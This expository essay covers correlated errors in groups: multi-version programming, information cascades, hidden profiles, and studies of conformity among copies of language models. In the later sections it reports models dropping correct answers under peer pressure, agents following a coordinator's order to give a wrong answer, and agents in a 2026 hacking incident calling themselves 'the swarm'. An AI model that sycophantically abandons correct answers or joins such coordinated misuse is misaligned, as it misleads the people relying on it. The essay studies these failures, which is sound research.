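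In a more realistic example, the average program fails on two inputs in 10,000, and no input causes more than a tenth of the programs to fail. Five programs voting together fail about 100 times less often than one program. An engineer who assumed that the programs fail independently would expect them to fail more than 100,000 times less often. Getting the failure rate below one in a billion takes 17 programs, instead of the five that would be enough if failures were independent.

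Voting works much less well when most programmers get some inputs wrong. As the number of programs grows, the failure rate approaches the share of inputs that more than half the programmers get wrong, plus half the share that exactly half get wrong. Dietrich and Spiekermann later found the same limit for juries, with misleading evidence in place of hard inputs. Adding programs can even increase the failure rate. In another of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, seven programs fail less often than any larger number, because a larger group is more likely to get the hardest inputs wrong, and this outweighs its gains on the other inputs.

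Difficulty in this sense depends on who is answering. The earlier tax question might be easy for most accountants, but its θ is close to 1 for those who learned from the outdated manual. Common training can therefore create a shared blind spot on a question that is not hard for anyone else. The same equation describes answers from copies of one AI model in the same context, if θ is the chance that the model gets a particular question wrong.

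### Nine members with one blind spot

Suppose nine members answer yes-or-no questions separately. On 10 percent of the questions, their shared blind spot, each member is wrong 90 percent of the time. On the rest, each is wrong 5 percent of the time. Within each kind of question, their mistakes are independent.

Each member errs on 13.5 percent of all questions. The variance of difficulty is 0.065, so two members are both wrong on 8.3 percent of questions, compared with 1.8 percent if their errors were independent. The correlation between their errors, ρ, is about 0.56, so the nine members count as about 1.65 independent ones.

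| Number of members voting | Majority wrong, ordinary questions | Majority wrong, blind-spot questions | Majority wrong, all questions | Prediction from independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 90% | 13.5% | 13.5% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 97.2% | 10.4% | 5.0% |
| 9 | 0.003% | 99.9% | 10.0% | 0.35% |

As in the earlier example of polling five copies, voting removes occasional mistakes but makes likely ones nearly certain. The group is wrong on about 10 percent of all questions, nearly 30 times the rate expected if members' errors were independent. Adding another hundred members would not lower the group's error rate.

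Disagreement also often fails to warn of a blind spot. On 39 percent of the blind-spot questions, all nine members give the same wrong answer. About one in 16 of the group's unanimous answers is wrong. If the members had the same overall error rate but made independent errors, fewer than one in ten million would be. Someone who knew only the members' average accuracy would therefore trust their unanimous answers far too much.

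The effective number of members isn't enough to predict the majority's accuracy. Members of a different group might err 45 percent of the time on 30 percent of questions and never on the rest. Each would also be wrong on 13.5 percent of questions overall. Their ρ would be about 0.36, so the formula would cap their effective number at 2.7. A majority vote among nine of them would be wrong on 11 percent of questions, hardly better than one member. But a majority vote among 1,001 would be wrong on only about 0.02 percent, because each member is more likely to be right than wrong on every question.

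Eckhardt and Lee also objected to describing joint failures with one correlation coefficient, because the chance of a shared error probably varies from input to input. Kaniovski found a family of juries for which correlation has no effect on the reliability of the verdict. For someone deciding whether to add members, this coefficient is a useful warning, but the existence of questions that most members get wrong matters more.

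### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, reported the best-known test of whether people who work separately fail independently. Their students wrote 27 programs from one specification, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against an incoming missile. The students were told not to discuss the project with one another, but they could consult any reference books.

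Each program first had to pass 200 randomly generated tests, with a different set for each program so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more cases and compared the results with those of another program, which had already gone through several million tests. This amounts to a private-answer test with the other program's results as the answer key and no discussion afterwards.

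Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99 percent of the cases. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the million cases, including two cases where eight failed. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced only about 126 cases with multiple failures. The difference was 100.51 standard deviations, and Knight and Leveson would have rejected independence at 2.33.

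Some of the shared mistakes were ordinary misunderstandings of mathematics. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either zero or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second possibility. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which would work with perfect precision but gives wrong answers in borderline cases on a real computer. The students had also named surprisingly similar parts of the problem as the hardest.

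About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggested that anyone may make mistakes on some parts of a problem, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. Another possibility was that testing removes random slips but leaves common misconceptions, which would make each program better but the remaining errors more correlated.

In the preliminary analysis, every common fault appeared in programs from both universities, so attending the same university does not explain the overlap. Experience did not prevent it either, since the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with other programs.

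Programs could share a misconception and still rarely fail on the same inputs. The cosine mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each affected program, but it made more than one program fail on the same case only eight times. Faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in different parts of two programs, could also cause failures on the same inputs. Someone looking for a shared blind spot therefore has to compare answers, because comparing the reasoning behind them could miss some overlaps and exaggerate others.

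### The dispute over the experiment

Supporters of N-version programming objected to the result, chiefly Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, who had developed the method, and several of his former students. They argued that Knight and Leveson had tested a casual classroom exercise, with small programs, no required development method, and far too few acceptance tests at 200. Avizienis conjectured that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. He and a colleague cited their own study of six flight-control programs, in which only one pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical.

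Knight and Leveson answered these objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, about five years after first presenting their results. They noted that their programs failed less often than those in the Los Angeles experiments that had published failure rates, and that the students had tested their own programs before the acceptance stage. The flight-control study counted identical faults, but the relevant question is whether programs fail at the same time, and its published papers reported no test of independence. Its 64-page specification also set many of the algorithms and intermediate results, which left the programmers less room to differ.

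The reply is partisan, but it cites a replication. In an experiment NASA organized, four universities produced 20 programs using a development method close to the one the critics favored. The group that analyzed them, which included John Kelly, one of those critics, also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. That is strong evidence that the original result did not come merely from careless students, although a different method might still reduce the overlap in failures.

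Voting reduced failures in the Knight and Leveson experiment. The average program failed on about 700 cases in a million, while voting groups of three failed on about 40. If failures had been independent, the groups would have failed on only about one. Knight and Leveson warned against relying on reliability figures that assumed independence, but they did not conclude that the method was useless, and they said their result might not extend to other programs.

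That caution may be hard to follow for the most critical systems. American aviation authorities require that catastrophic failures be "extremely improbable," which in practice means no more than about one per billion hours of operation. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at such low failure rates. An engineer can measure joint failures that happen a thousand times in a million cases, but failures this rare are too infrequent to measure.

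The question has become practical again because AI has made programs easy to write. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun asking language models for many versions of the same program. Copies of one model start with much less variety than Knight and Leveson's students, who had different teachers and work histories but still wrote programs that failed together ten times as often as expected by chance.

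### Asking one person twice

Copies of a model are in some ways more like one person answering repeatedly than like a group of people. The psychologists Edward Vul and Harold Pashler studied repeated guesses by the same person in *Measuring the Crowd Within* (2008). They asked 428 people eight factual questions with numerical answers, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. They then asked for a second guess that participants hadn't been told to expect, half of them immediately and the other half three weeks later.

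The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone. This suggests that each guess is a somewhat random draw from what the person believes, rather than a single stored number they look up each time. Some of the error therefore differs between the two guesses and partly cancels out when they are averaged.

Averaging in another person's guess helped much more. An immediate second guess from the same person gave about a tenth of that benefit, and one made three weeks later gave about a third. One person's guesses share that person's false beliefs, and averaging can't remove an error that both guesses contain. If someone thinks the United States has far more airports than it does, both guesses will probably be too high. Two people can share a misconception too, so even the second person was not a fully independent source.

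The delay probably mattered because people who guess again immediately remember their first answer and stay close to it. After three weeks they have forgotten it, and perhaps also the facts they used to reach it. A fresh copy of an AI model has no earlier guess to remember unless someone puts one in the copy's context, so it is more like the person who comes back after three weeks, still holding the same false beliefs.

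## Following others for good reasons: information cascades and discussion of what everyone knows

A group can also go wrong when its members have good evidence of their own and want only to be right. Suppose two scientific journals have rejected a paper, and a referee at a third journal hears about it. Even if the paper looks sound to her, she has reason to doubt it, because the earlier referees may have found a flaw that she missed. If she recommends rejection for that reason, a referee at a fourth journal will know of three rejections, although the third was based on the first two. This can happen even if none of the referees cares what the others think of her. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) use a similar example in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* to introduce the information cascade, in which each person sensibly follows earlier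 choices and ignores their own evidence.

### A line of farmers

In an invented example of their simplest model, farmers decide one after another whether to plant a new seed that is equally likely to be better or worse than the old one. Each has tried the seed on a small private plot. These trials are right two times in three, and their errors are independent. Farmers can see what their neighbors have planted but not the results of their neighbors' trials. When the evidence is evenly balanced, they toss a coin.

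Ana decides first, with only her own trial to go on, and plants the new seed because it did well. Ben can infer that her trial succeeded. If his trial also succeeded, he plants the seed. If it failed, the two results cancel out and he tosses a coin.

Suppose Ben plants the new seed too, and Carla is next. Ana's choice puts the odds that the new seed is better at 2 to 1. Ben's choice is weaker evidence, because he may have tossed a coin. He would plant it five times in six if it is better and four times in six if it is worse, so the odds rise only to 5 to 2. If Carla's own trial failed, the odds halve to 5 to 4. The new seed is still more likely to be better, so she plants it despite her own evidence.

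Dan knows that Carla would have planted whatever her trial showed, so he learns nothing from her choice. He faces the same odds she did and also plants, and so does everyone after him. The hundredth farmer sees 99 fields of the new seed, but the evidence from those fields is still only 5 to 2.

If Ana and Ben had chosen differently, their trials would have canceled out and Carla would have been in the same position as Ana. Each new pair of farmers therefore has a 5/9 chance of starting a correct cascade, a 2/9 chance of starting a wrong one and a 2/9 chance of starting none. Fewer than one line in 1,000 gets past ten farmers without a cascade. Correct cascades outnumber wrong ones by 5 to 2, so 2/7 of long lines (about 29 percent) end in a wrong one.

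A farmer who ignored the neighbors would be right 67 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for an endless line of farmers who follow one another. Following is therefore sensible but helps only a little. Three farmers who compared their trial results and went with the majority would be right 74 percent of the time, and 101 farmers would be right more than 99.9 percent of the time. Even if each trial were right 90 percent of the time, about 6 percent of lines would still end in a wrong cascade.

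The farmers in line waste evidence because they see only one another's choices. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that if farmers could see every trial result, a long enough run of contrary results would eventually change their behavior. Cascades are also fragile. Suppose an agricultural college publishes one more failed trial, no more reliable than the farmers' own. The odds fall from 5:2 to 5:4, and the next farmer whose own trial failed will refuse the seed. Bikhchandani and colleagues contrast this with conformity that people enforce through sanctions, which becomes harder to break the longer it lasts. A group affected by groupthink, as Janis described it, would probably explain away the college's result.

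### Do people really reason like this?

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the model in 1997. In each round, participants privately saw a draw from one of two urns, announced in turn which urn they thought was being used, and earned money for being right. Cascades formed in most rounds where the early announcements made it rational to follow others. In *Information Cascades* (2001), Hung and Plott replicated the experiment, added a version that rewarded conformity, and observed substantial cascades.

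Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, doubted that people in such experiments reason as Carla did. In their own experiment, the simple rule "follow your own signal" explained choices much better than correct calculation of the odds. The two explanations are often hard to tell apart because they predict the same choice whenever a person's own evidence agrees with the crowd's. If Huck and Oechssler are right, people's tendency to stick with their own evidence gives groups some protection against cascades. A farmer who trusts her own failed trial when the odds favor the crowd's choice is slightly more likely to choose wrongly, but later farmers learn something from her choice.

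### Estimates that converge

Many group judgments are numerical estimates, not choices between two options. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students at ETH Zurich to estimate six quantities, such as the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006. The students worked in groups of 12, but each sat in an isolated cubicle and gave five estimates in a row for each question. After each round, they saw the group's average on some questions, everyone's estimates on others, and neither on the rest. They earned money only for accuracy, not for agreeing.

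After the students saw one another's estimates, their estimates converged and they became more confident, but the group's average did not become significantly more accurate. In a sorted list of the 12 estimates, the correct answer was about one place nearer to the edge than before, so someone who assumed that it lay near the middle of the group's estimates would have been more likely to be wrong.

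Farrell (2011), in *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd*, replied that the students' individual estimates had improved. Lorenz's team answered in *Reply to Farrell* (2011) that this was to be expected, because of a simple identity:

**average individual error = error of the group's average + spread of the estimates**

Suppose the true number is 100 and two people guess 60 and 120. Their average is 90. By the identity, the average squared error of their guesses (1,000) equals the squared error of their average (100) plus the variance of their guesses (900). After seeing each other's guesses, they move to 85 and 95, and the identity becomes 125 = 100 + 25. Both people are closer to the truth, but their average is still 90, and the truth no longer lies between their guesses.

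Influence can also improve a group's estimate. Becker and Brackbill reported that it did so reliably in decentralized networks, where no one has much more influence than anyone else. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalyzed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found no kind of network that was always best. When a few people start with wildly high guesses, giving some members extra influence tends to help, because those members are unlikely to have made the wild guesses. When the first estimates are more evenly spread, equal influence works better.

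Part of the disagreement probably comes from how researchers average the estimates. The plain average of the Zurich students' first guesses about murders was 838, far above the true figure of 198, because a few guesses were enormous. Lorenz and colleagues used the geometric mean, which gives such guesses much less weight and came to 174. Discussion that lowers a few enormous guesses can greatly improve the plain average while hardly changing the geometric mean.

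*Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) concludes from a mathematical model that whether social influence helps or harms a crowd depends on how diverse and accurate the crowd is to begin with, so neither is true in general. Copies of an AI model given the same context will often start with similar answers, so they have less diversity to lose and fewer different errors to average out.

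### Talking about what everyone knows

People often leave out the evidence that matters most when they talk, although full conversation ought to prevent cascades by letting them explain their evidence as well as announce their choices. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose a student body president from three invented candidates. Candidate A was the best, with eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C each had four good and four bad. When every member read the full descriptions, 83 percent of groups chose A.

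Stasser and Titus then divided the facts among the members. In one version, each member learned only two of A's good points and all four of A's bad points, but all four of B's good points and only one of B's bad points. Together, the group still had every fact about both candidates, but its members tended to arrive preferring B. Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile, because no member can see from their own facts which option is best. Across this version and another meant to divide members between B and C, only 18 percent of groups chose A.

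In Stasser and Titus's explanation, people mention only some of what they know, so a fact is more likely to come up when more members know it. This can happen without anyone suppressing a doubt. In a group of four, if each member has a 30 percent chance of mentioning any fact they know, the group will hear a fact that all four know 76 percent of the time, but a fact that only one knows 30 percent of the time. Members also tend to recall and mention facts that support the option they already prefer, which in a hidden profile is the wrong one. They do this partly because people expect one another to argue for their own side.

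In 2012 Lu, Yuan and McLeod pooled 65 studies of hidden profiles from 25 years. Groups mentioned far more of the facts everyone had than of those only one member had, a difference of two standard deviations. Groups with divided facts were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members all had full information.

Repeating facts that everyone already knows does little to improve a group's decisions. In Winquist and Larson's *Information pooling* (1998), groups of three had to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. They spent more time on shared facts, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions. Later experiments suggested that almost half of human groups would still fail to reach the right decision even if members shared every relevant fact, because people judge new facts in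 light of the preference they arrived with.

### Copies with different documents

An organization of AI copies could easily create hidden profiles by giving each copy different files to read. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduced HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks, and tested 15 language models on it. Each group consisted of copies of one model that received different facts.

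In one task, four agents must choose between West City, East Town and North Hill. They all know that West City has well-supplied hotels and a bridge, that East Town has a shelter and a tunnel, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Nobody tells them that the rest of their information differs. One agent knows that the river is just below the bridge, another that a dam upstream is about to release water, a third that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth that a fire has stopped the truck. Once the agents combine these facts, they can see that North Hill, which also has a driveway, is the only good choice.

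| Group | Right before discussion | Right after discussion | Right when given all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, 3 tasks | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| Copies of GPT-4.1, 3 tasks | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |
| Copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 65 tasks | 21.7% | 67.1% | 98.1% |
| All 15 models, 65 tasks | 8.2% to 21.7% | 30.1% on average | 80.7% on average |

Discussion helped most models, but groups still did far worse than a single copy given all the facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best. Versions of GPT-5 reasoned well alone but did not do substantially better in groups than the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini. The strongest of these models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better, though Li and colleagues found that how well a model reasoned alone did not reliably predict how well it did in a group.

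In a further test on 18 of the tasks, groups of GPT-4.1 agents were normally right 3.7 percent of the time. When the experimenters added everything each agent knew to its opening message, accuracy rose to 92.6 percent. So the copies could use the facts once they had them, unlike the people who clung to their first preferences. But on the three tasks in the table, telling the agents to share all their information raised accuracy only from 23.3 to 46.7 percent. Li and colleagues conclude that agents fail to consider what others might know and have not yet mentioned.

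Premature agreement may also cause some of the failure, since weaker models quickly wrote things like "I agree—let's choose East Town." Making one of four GPT-4.1 agents argue against the others raised accuracy from 23.3 to 49.2 percent. But the same change lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 88.9 to 30.6 percent, so early agreement can't be the whole explanation for every model. A short procedure worked more consistently. Each agent spent two rounds sharing one or two important facts and giving a reason why the leading option might be wrong, then summed up the evidence and voted. This raised accuracy on the 18 tasks to between 73 and 80 percent for all three models that Li and colleagues tried, even though the agents weren't told that their information differed.

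Larger groups seemed to gain less from talking. Discussion added 35 percentage points in groups of three and less than one point in groups of seven. However, groups of different sizes faced different tasks, and each size above four had only five tasks. The benchmark also can't show how often hidden profiles occur in real work, because GPT-4.1 wrote 57 of the 65 tasks, and Li and colleagues kept only those on which GPT-4.1 agents usually failed before discussion when the facts were divided among them.

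Two later papers build on HiddenBench. *BASIS* (2026) runs the same 65 tasks but also instructs each agent to consider what the others may know, lack or believe. *Consilience* (2026) argues that a system must manage the discussion by deciding when to draw out missing evidence, challenge a conclusion or stop.

### What private answers reveal

The private-answer test detects a wrong cascade well. It records what each person would believe from their own evidence alone, which *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), a later survey of the theory, calls a "private belief". In a long line of farmers, most private answers will be right even when nearly every field is wrong. This pattern looks the same as groupthink, and asking people again afterwards may not separate the two, because Carla really believes that the new seed is the better bet. But she would readily mention her failed trial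 if anyone asked, whereas Schlesinger kept his objections out of the meetings.

Copies can start a cascade even with identical contexts, because their answers vary at random. Suppose a model gets a yes-or-no question right two times in three. If 101 copies answer separately, the majority will almost always be right. If they instead answer in turn and treat earlier answers as the farmers do, they will settle on the wrong answer 29 percent of the time. If the model gets the question wrong two times in three, the majority will almost always be wrong, while copies answering in turn will settle on the right answer 29 percent of the time, by luck.

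An investigator who relies on the private-answer test alone can mistake a hidden profile for a shared blind spot, because in both cases most members are wrong before they talk. A vote before discussion would not fix a hidden profile, even though the members together have all the evidence they need. To tell the two problems apart, the investigator can give one member all the facts and see whether the answer changes. This is hard with a committee that has already met, but easy with a fresh copy of a model.

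| What went wrong | Most private answers | Group's answer | One member given all the group's evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groupthink | Usually right | Wrong | Usually right |
| Wrong cascade in a long line | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Hidden profile | Wrong | Wrong | Usually right |
| Shared blind spot | Wrong | Wrong | Usually wrong |

Real groups will not always fit one row. In HiddenBench, single agents given all the facts were still wrong about 19 percent of the time, and better discussion alone would probably not have fixed those errors.

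### Counting the same evidence twice

The cascade is fragile only if the hundredth farmer realizes that 97 of the 99 planted fields add nothing to the case for the new seed. If she mistook just ten of those fields for successful trials, she would put the odds at 1,024 to 1 instead of 5 to 2, and the college's failed trial would hardly affect her.

This mistake does more harm when members are identical, because even their separate answers are partly the same evidence. Suppose a copy learns that eight others have separately chosen the same answer to a yes-or-no question, and that each is normally right 70 percent of the time. The probability that the answer is right would be 99.9 percent if their errors were independent, but only 70 percent if they always erred together. With an error correlation of 0.4, the eight count as about two independent members, which suggests a probability of around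 84 percent.

People tend to trust agreement too much, as the Zurich students and the traders in Levine and colleagues' uniform markets seem to have done. Copies have a further disadvantage because they evaluate each other's arguments with the same weights that produced them, so an argument that rests on a false belief from training will probably look sound to every copy that reads it. Copies are also likely to make similar judgments about which facts are worth mentioning, so when one leaves out a detail that seems minor, the others may not think to ask for it.

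## Do language models conform to one another?

Experiments suggest that copies of an AI model aren't immune to groupthink, even if groupthink serves to protect members' self-esteem, as Janis thought. Language models often give up correct answers when other participants state a wrong one, and several models change their votes when the prompt mentions that others will see them. But models also give up correct answers when the wrong answer isn't attributed to anyone, so much of what researchers call conformity in models is probably informational influence.

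### Janis's conditions among AI agents

Most of the conditions Janis listed have at least a rough counterpart in a group of AI agents, even if the motive he proposed does not.

| Janis's condition | Closest counterpart among AI agents |
|---|---|
| Insulation from outsiders | Agents that read little except one another's messages |
| A leader who promotes an answer | A coordinating agent that gives the others instructions |
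| No methodical procedure | An open-ended conversation with no required comparison of options |
| Similar backgrounds | The same weights, and often the same instructions |
| Cohesion | No known attachment, but labels can mark other agents as belonging to the same group |
| A serious threat and no better option in sight | Perhaps a deadline or a performance review that the prompt mentions |
| Low self-esteem | None known |

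A coordinating agent can have more power than Janis's leaders did. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) tested agents built on four models. A coordinator told the agents to state a particular wrong answer whatever they believed, and they complied almost every time. A group of agents can therefore be unanimous and wrong because its members obey, even if they have no tendency to seek agreement.

The last condition is the hardest to apply to AI copies. A copy's context can contain a record of its failed attempts, but it is unclear whether this record makes the copy more deferential.

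Training may lead language models to conform, much as reluctance to create disunity leads people to. Developers commonly adjust a model using people's ratings of its answers, and raters tend to favor answers that agree with them. Models can therefore learn to agree with users who are wrong, a habit known as sycophancy. Reid and colleagues believe this habit carries over to how models treat other agents.

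In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) doubt this explanation. Training rewarded models for pleasing the user, not other agents in the conversation. A habit of pleasing people should also make models follow human majorities most closely, but in their experiments AI majorities had more influence. They think the more likely source is the text models learn from, which has many examples of people trusting insiders and doubting outsiders. But in *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2025) cite an earlier study in which models trained to follow instructions were especially likely to conform when unsure. Soffer and colleagues tested only models with such training, so their results can't separate its effects from those of the text.

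### Asch's experiment with a model as the participant

Most of these tests follow Asch's 1951 line-matching experiment, whose task Deutsch and Gerard later used. According to *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026), volunteers gave the wrong answer 2.8 percent of the time when one confederate did, 12.8 percent with two confederates and 33.3 percent with three, and adding more had little further effect. Asch also found that a single ally who gave the correct answer reduced the rate from about 32 percent to 5.5 percent.

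In the AI version, the confederates are usually just lines of text in the prompt. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, an early benchmark of this kind from 2025, found that models conformed more when the majority was larger and the interaction longer.

In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) wanted a task as natural for a model as comparing lines is for a person. They chose ten sentences with a missing word, such as one about the "_____ destruction of the rainforest," and had six frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each fill every blank 100 times. One model filled the rainforest blank with "relentless" most often.

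The models then answered multiple-choice questions about the same blanks, 100 times alone and 100 times after reading the answers of one, two, five or ten invented participants. Each question offered two candidate words, and the participants all chose the one the model had picked less often when alone. The table shows how far the models moved toward the answer of ten participants when the other word was the models' own favorite.

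| The participants' word | Average shift toward it |
|---|---|
| One the model often wrote itself | 49 points |
| One it never wrote, with nearly the same meaning as its favorite | 30 points |
| One it never wrote, with a partly different meaning | 24 points |
| One it never wrote, with a very different meaning | 0 points |

A single participant shifted the models 22 points toward a word they often wrote themselves. As in Asch's experiment, the effect leveled off, with little change between five participants and ten. With ten, the average shift toward such words ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

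Asch's volunteers accepted a plainly wrong line about a third of the time, but the models almost never accepted a far-fetched word. We would expect this if the models treat other answers as evidence. If ten matching answers multiply the odds in favor of a word by 20, a word that started with a 20 percent chance would rise to 83 percent, while one that started at 1 in 10,000 would rise to only 0.2 percent.

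Rajasekaran and Vasileiou call the shift toward a model's own words informational influence, and the shift toward words it never wrote closer to normative influence. They use these terms as labels, without claiming that a model experiences social pressure. Even the labels are doubtful, because a word that a model never wrote in 100 attempts could still be quite plausible to it. The blanks also have no single correct answer, so replacing one good word with another does no harm. The researchers raise, but did not test, the more worrying possibility that a series of small, plausible steps could lead a model far from its original answer.

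### A wrong answer with no speaker

An invented majority tells the model that other participants disagree, and it also puts a wrong answer in the prompt several times. Hu and Qu (2026) separated the two in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*. They asked six small open models questions from seven test sets, inserted some text after each answer, and asked again. In most versions, the text stated one wrong answer six times, usually whichever wrong answer the model ranked as most likely. They counted how many initially correct answers the models changed.

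| Text inserted before the second attempt | Correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders, such as to review the question | 19.7% |
| "The answer is" and the wrong option, six times, with no speaker | 66.5% |
| The same statement from six numbered people | 57.4% |
| Similar statements from named peers in a conversational style | 66.8% |
| The same statement from a panel of expert professors | 79.4% |

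Attributing the statement to ordinary speakers added nothing to its effect, and attributing it to numbered people reduced the effect. Naming experts as the source added 12.9 points, but expertise is a good reason to take an answer seriously, so this too looks informational. In a separate test on two of the models, attributing the statement to either an expert or a retrieved reference made them abandon about 99 percent of their correct answers. Calling the same text an unrelated random string reduced the figure to 52 percent. The effect could also help, since the models corrected 63.1 percent of their initial mistakes when the repeated answer was correct.

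A model could read a bare statement such as "The answer is B" as coming from the person asking the question or from an answer key, and either would be a better authority than six strangers. If models read it this way, the comparison understates the influence of peers. In another test on the same two models, one bare statement overturned 91.6 percent of correct answers, compared with 74.7 percent for six copies of it and 51.3 percent for one named speaker. Hu and Qu say they removed only the explicit speaker, and they point out that the wrong answer still overturned 67.7 percent of correct ones when it appeared in a corrupted log file.

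The models had at most nine billion weights, so the exact percentages may not apply to larger ones. Still, an Asch-style test can't show how much of a model's shift is social unless it includes a version with no speaker, and Rajasekaran and Vasileiou's experiment didn't include one.

### Uncertainty and the weight of other opinions

Zhong and colleagues measured informational influence more directly with a version of the cascade experiment. Nine models played a doctor, a lawyer and an investment analyst. In each case a model received its own piece of evidence and the decisions of one to three advisers, all with the same stated reliability. A model that combined the evidence correctly would give each source a weight of 1.

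| Task | Reliability of each source | Weight on own evidence | Weight on each adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 70% | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Medical | 66.7% | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Legal | 55% | 0.81 | 1.55 |

In the investment and medical tasks, the models gave every source too little weight. In the legal task, where each source was barely more accurate than chance, they gave the advisers far too much weight. When their own evidence and the advisers' decisions canceled out, they followed their own evidence only 40 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent in the investment task.

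Zhong and colleagues call the legal result "normative-like" and compare it to groupthink. A simpler explanation is that the models treated experienced lawyers as more reliable than the stated 55 percent, as many people would. That would be a mistake in weighing evidence, which doesn't require a wish for approval. The tasks also differed in subject, not just in uncertainty. The mistake was small in practice. When a model's own evidence and two advisers agreed, the correct confidence was 65 percent, and the models reported 68 percent on average.

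Other experiments support the broader finding that uncertainty makes models easier to sway. Soffer and colleagues found that each model tended to conform most on the tasks that were hardest for the other models.

### Labels that carry no evidence

A group label tests social influence better when it is unrelated to who is likely to be right. Soffer and colleagues showed 12 open models the answers of seven scripted participants, who all chose the same wrong option. They used nine tasks, including a text version of Asch's lines, and counted only questions that a model had answered correctly alone. In some trials, the prompt also assigned the model and the participants to groups. The pairs of groups were Group Blue and Group Green, which were arbitrary labels; AI assistants and humans; and the model's own family and GPT models.

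| Wrong majority | People, in a 1990 study | Models answering immediately | Models reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| No group labels | 32% | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| From the participant's own group | 58% | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| From the other group | 8% | 7.6% | 5.6% |

Group labels changed how much the models conformed in the same directions as they do for people, but much less. Arbitrary colors increased resistance to outsiders the most, reducing conformity from 13.3 to 4.2 percent. A color is not evidence about accuracy, so this is hard to explain as a sensible use of information. It may be a habit learned from text about people. Agents can also create such labels themselves, as those in the July 2026 hacking incident at Hugging Face did when they called themselves "the swarm."

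The same-family condition comes closest to an organization of copies. A wrong majority from the model's own family produced 16.4 percent conformity. The increase was not statistically significant, although 10 of the 12 models conformed more. Soffer and colleagues attribute the weak result to one small model, Llama 3.2 3B, which conformed less under every kind of label. The increase is significant without that model, but this is weak evidence because the unusual model was removed after the results were known. Models of one family are also less alike than copies. The experiment suggests that a shared identity might strengthen conformity among copies, but does not establish it.

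A correct ally reduced conformity much less in models than in Asch's volunteers. With no group labels, one ally left average conformity almost unchanged, at 14.1 percent instead of 13.3. The four largest models conformed slightly less, but the smaller ones mostly kept giving the wrong answer until correct participants approached a majority. This looks more like counting answers than needing company to dissent. With group labels, an outsider who gave the correct answer against a wrong majority from the model's own group raised conformity to 21.4 percent.

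Asking the models to reason step by step halved conformity, and the average differences between own-group and other-group majorities were no longer significant. Many current AI agents reason before they answer, so the effect on them is probably smaller than the figures for immediate answers suggest. Reasoning and training to resist peers can both also make a model less likely to accept a correct consensus.

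### Votes that others can see

Only the experiment by Bito and colleagues directly varied whether others would know how a model had voted. The model reads that it is in a meeting of 20 people who must choose whether to display a banana or an apple in a room. It also reads that it privately prefers one fruit and that several other members prefer the alternative. In one version of the prompt, everyone will see who cast each vote, and in another the ballot is secret. The others' opinions are the same in both versions, so they provide the same evidence. If the model follows them more often when the ballot is named, the visibility of its vote must have made the difference.

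Four of the six models conformed more when the ballot was named. GPT-5.1 did not respond to the named ballot alone, but it conformed more when the prompt also said that the vote would count in a performance review or that the team would keep working together. The sixth model, Llama 3.1 8B, did not respond to any of these changes.

Bito and colleagues also tested informational influence by telling the models that the others had inspected the room's wall color and lighting. Every model except Llama 3.1 8B then followed the others more often. In further tests, four of the six models were more likely to follow a speaker whom others had supported in past meetings. For three, some of this effect carried over to a different speaker who wore the same color shirt.

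In the larger Llama 3.1 70B, Bito and colleagues also compared how the sentence about a named ballot and the sentence about inspecting the room changed the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. The changes pointed in different directions through roughly the first 25 layers and became similar only in the last few, where the model selects its vote. They suggest that normative and informational conformity may have different internal mechanisms. But two sentences with different meanings should produce different activations anyway, so this comparison is weak evidence about motives.

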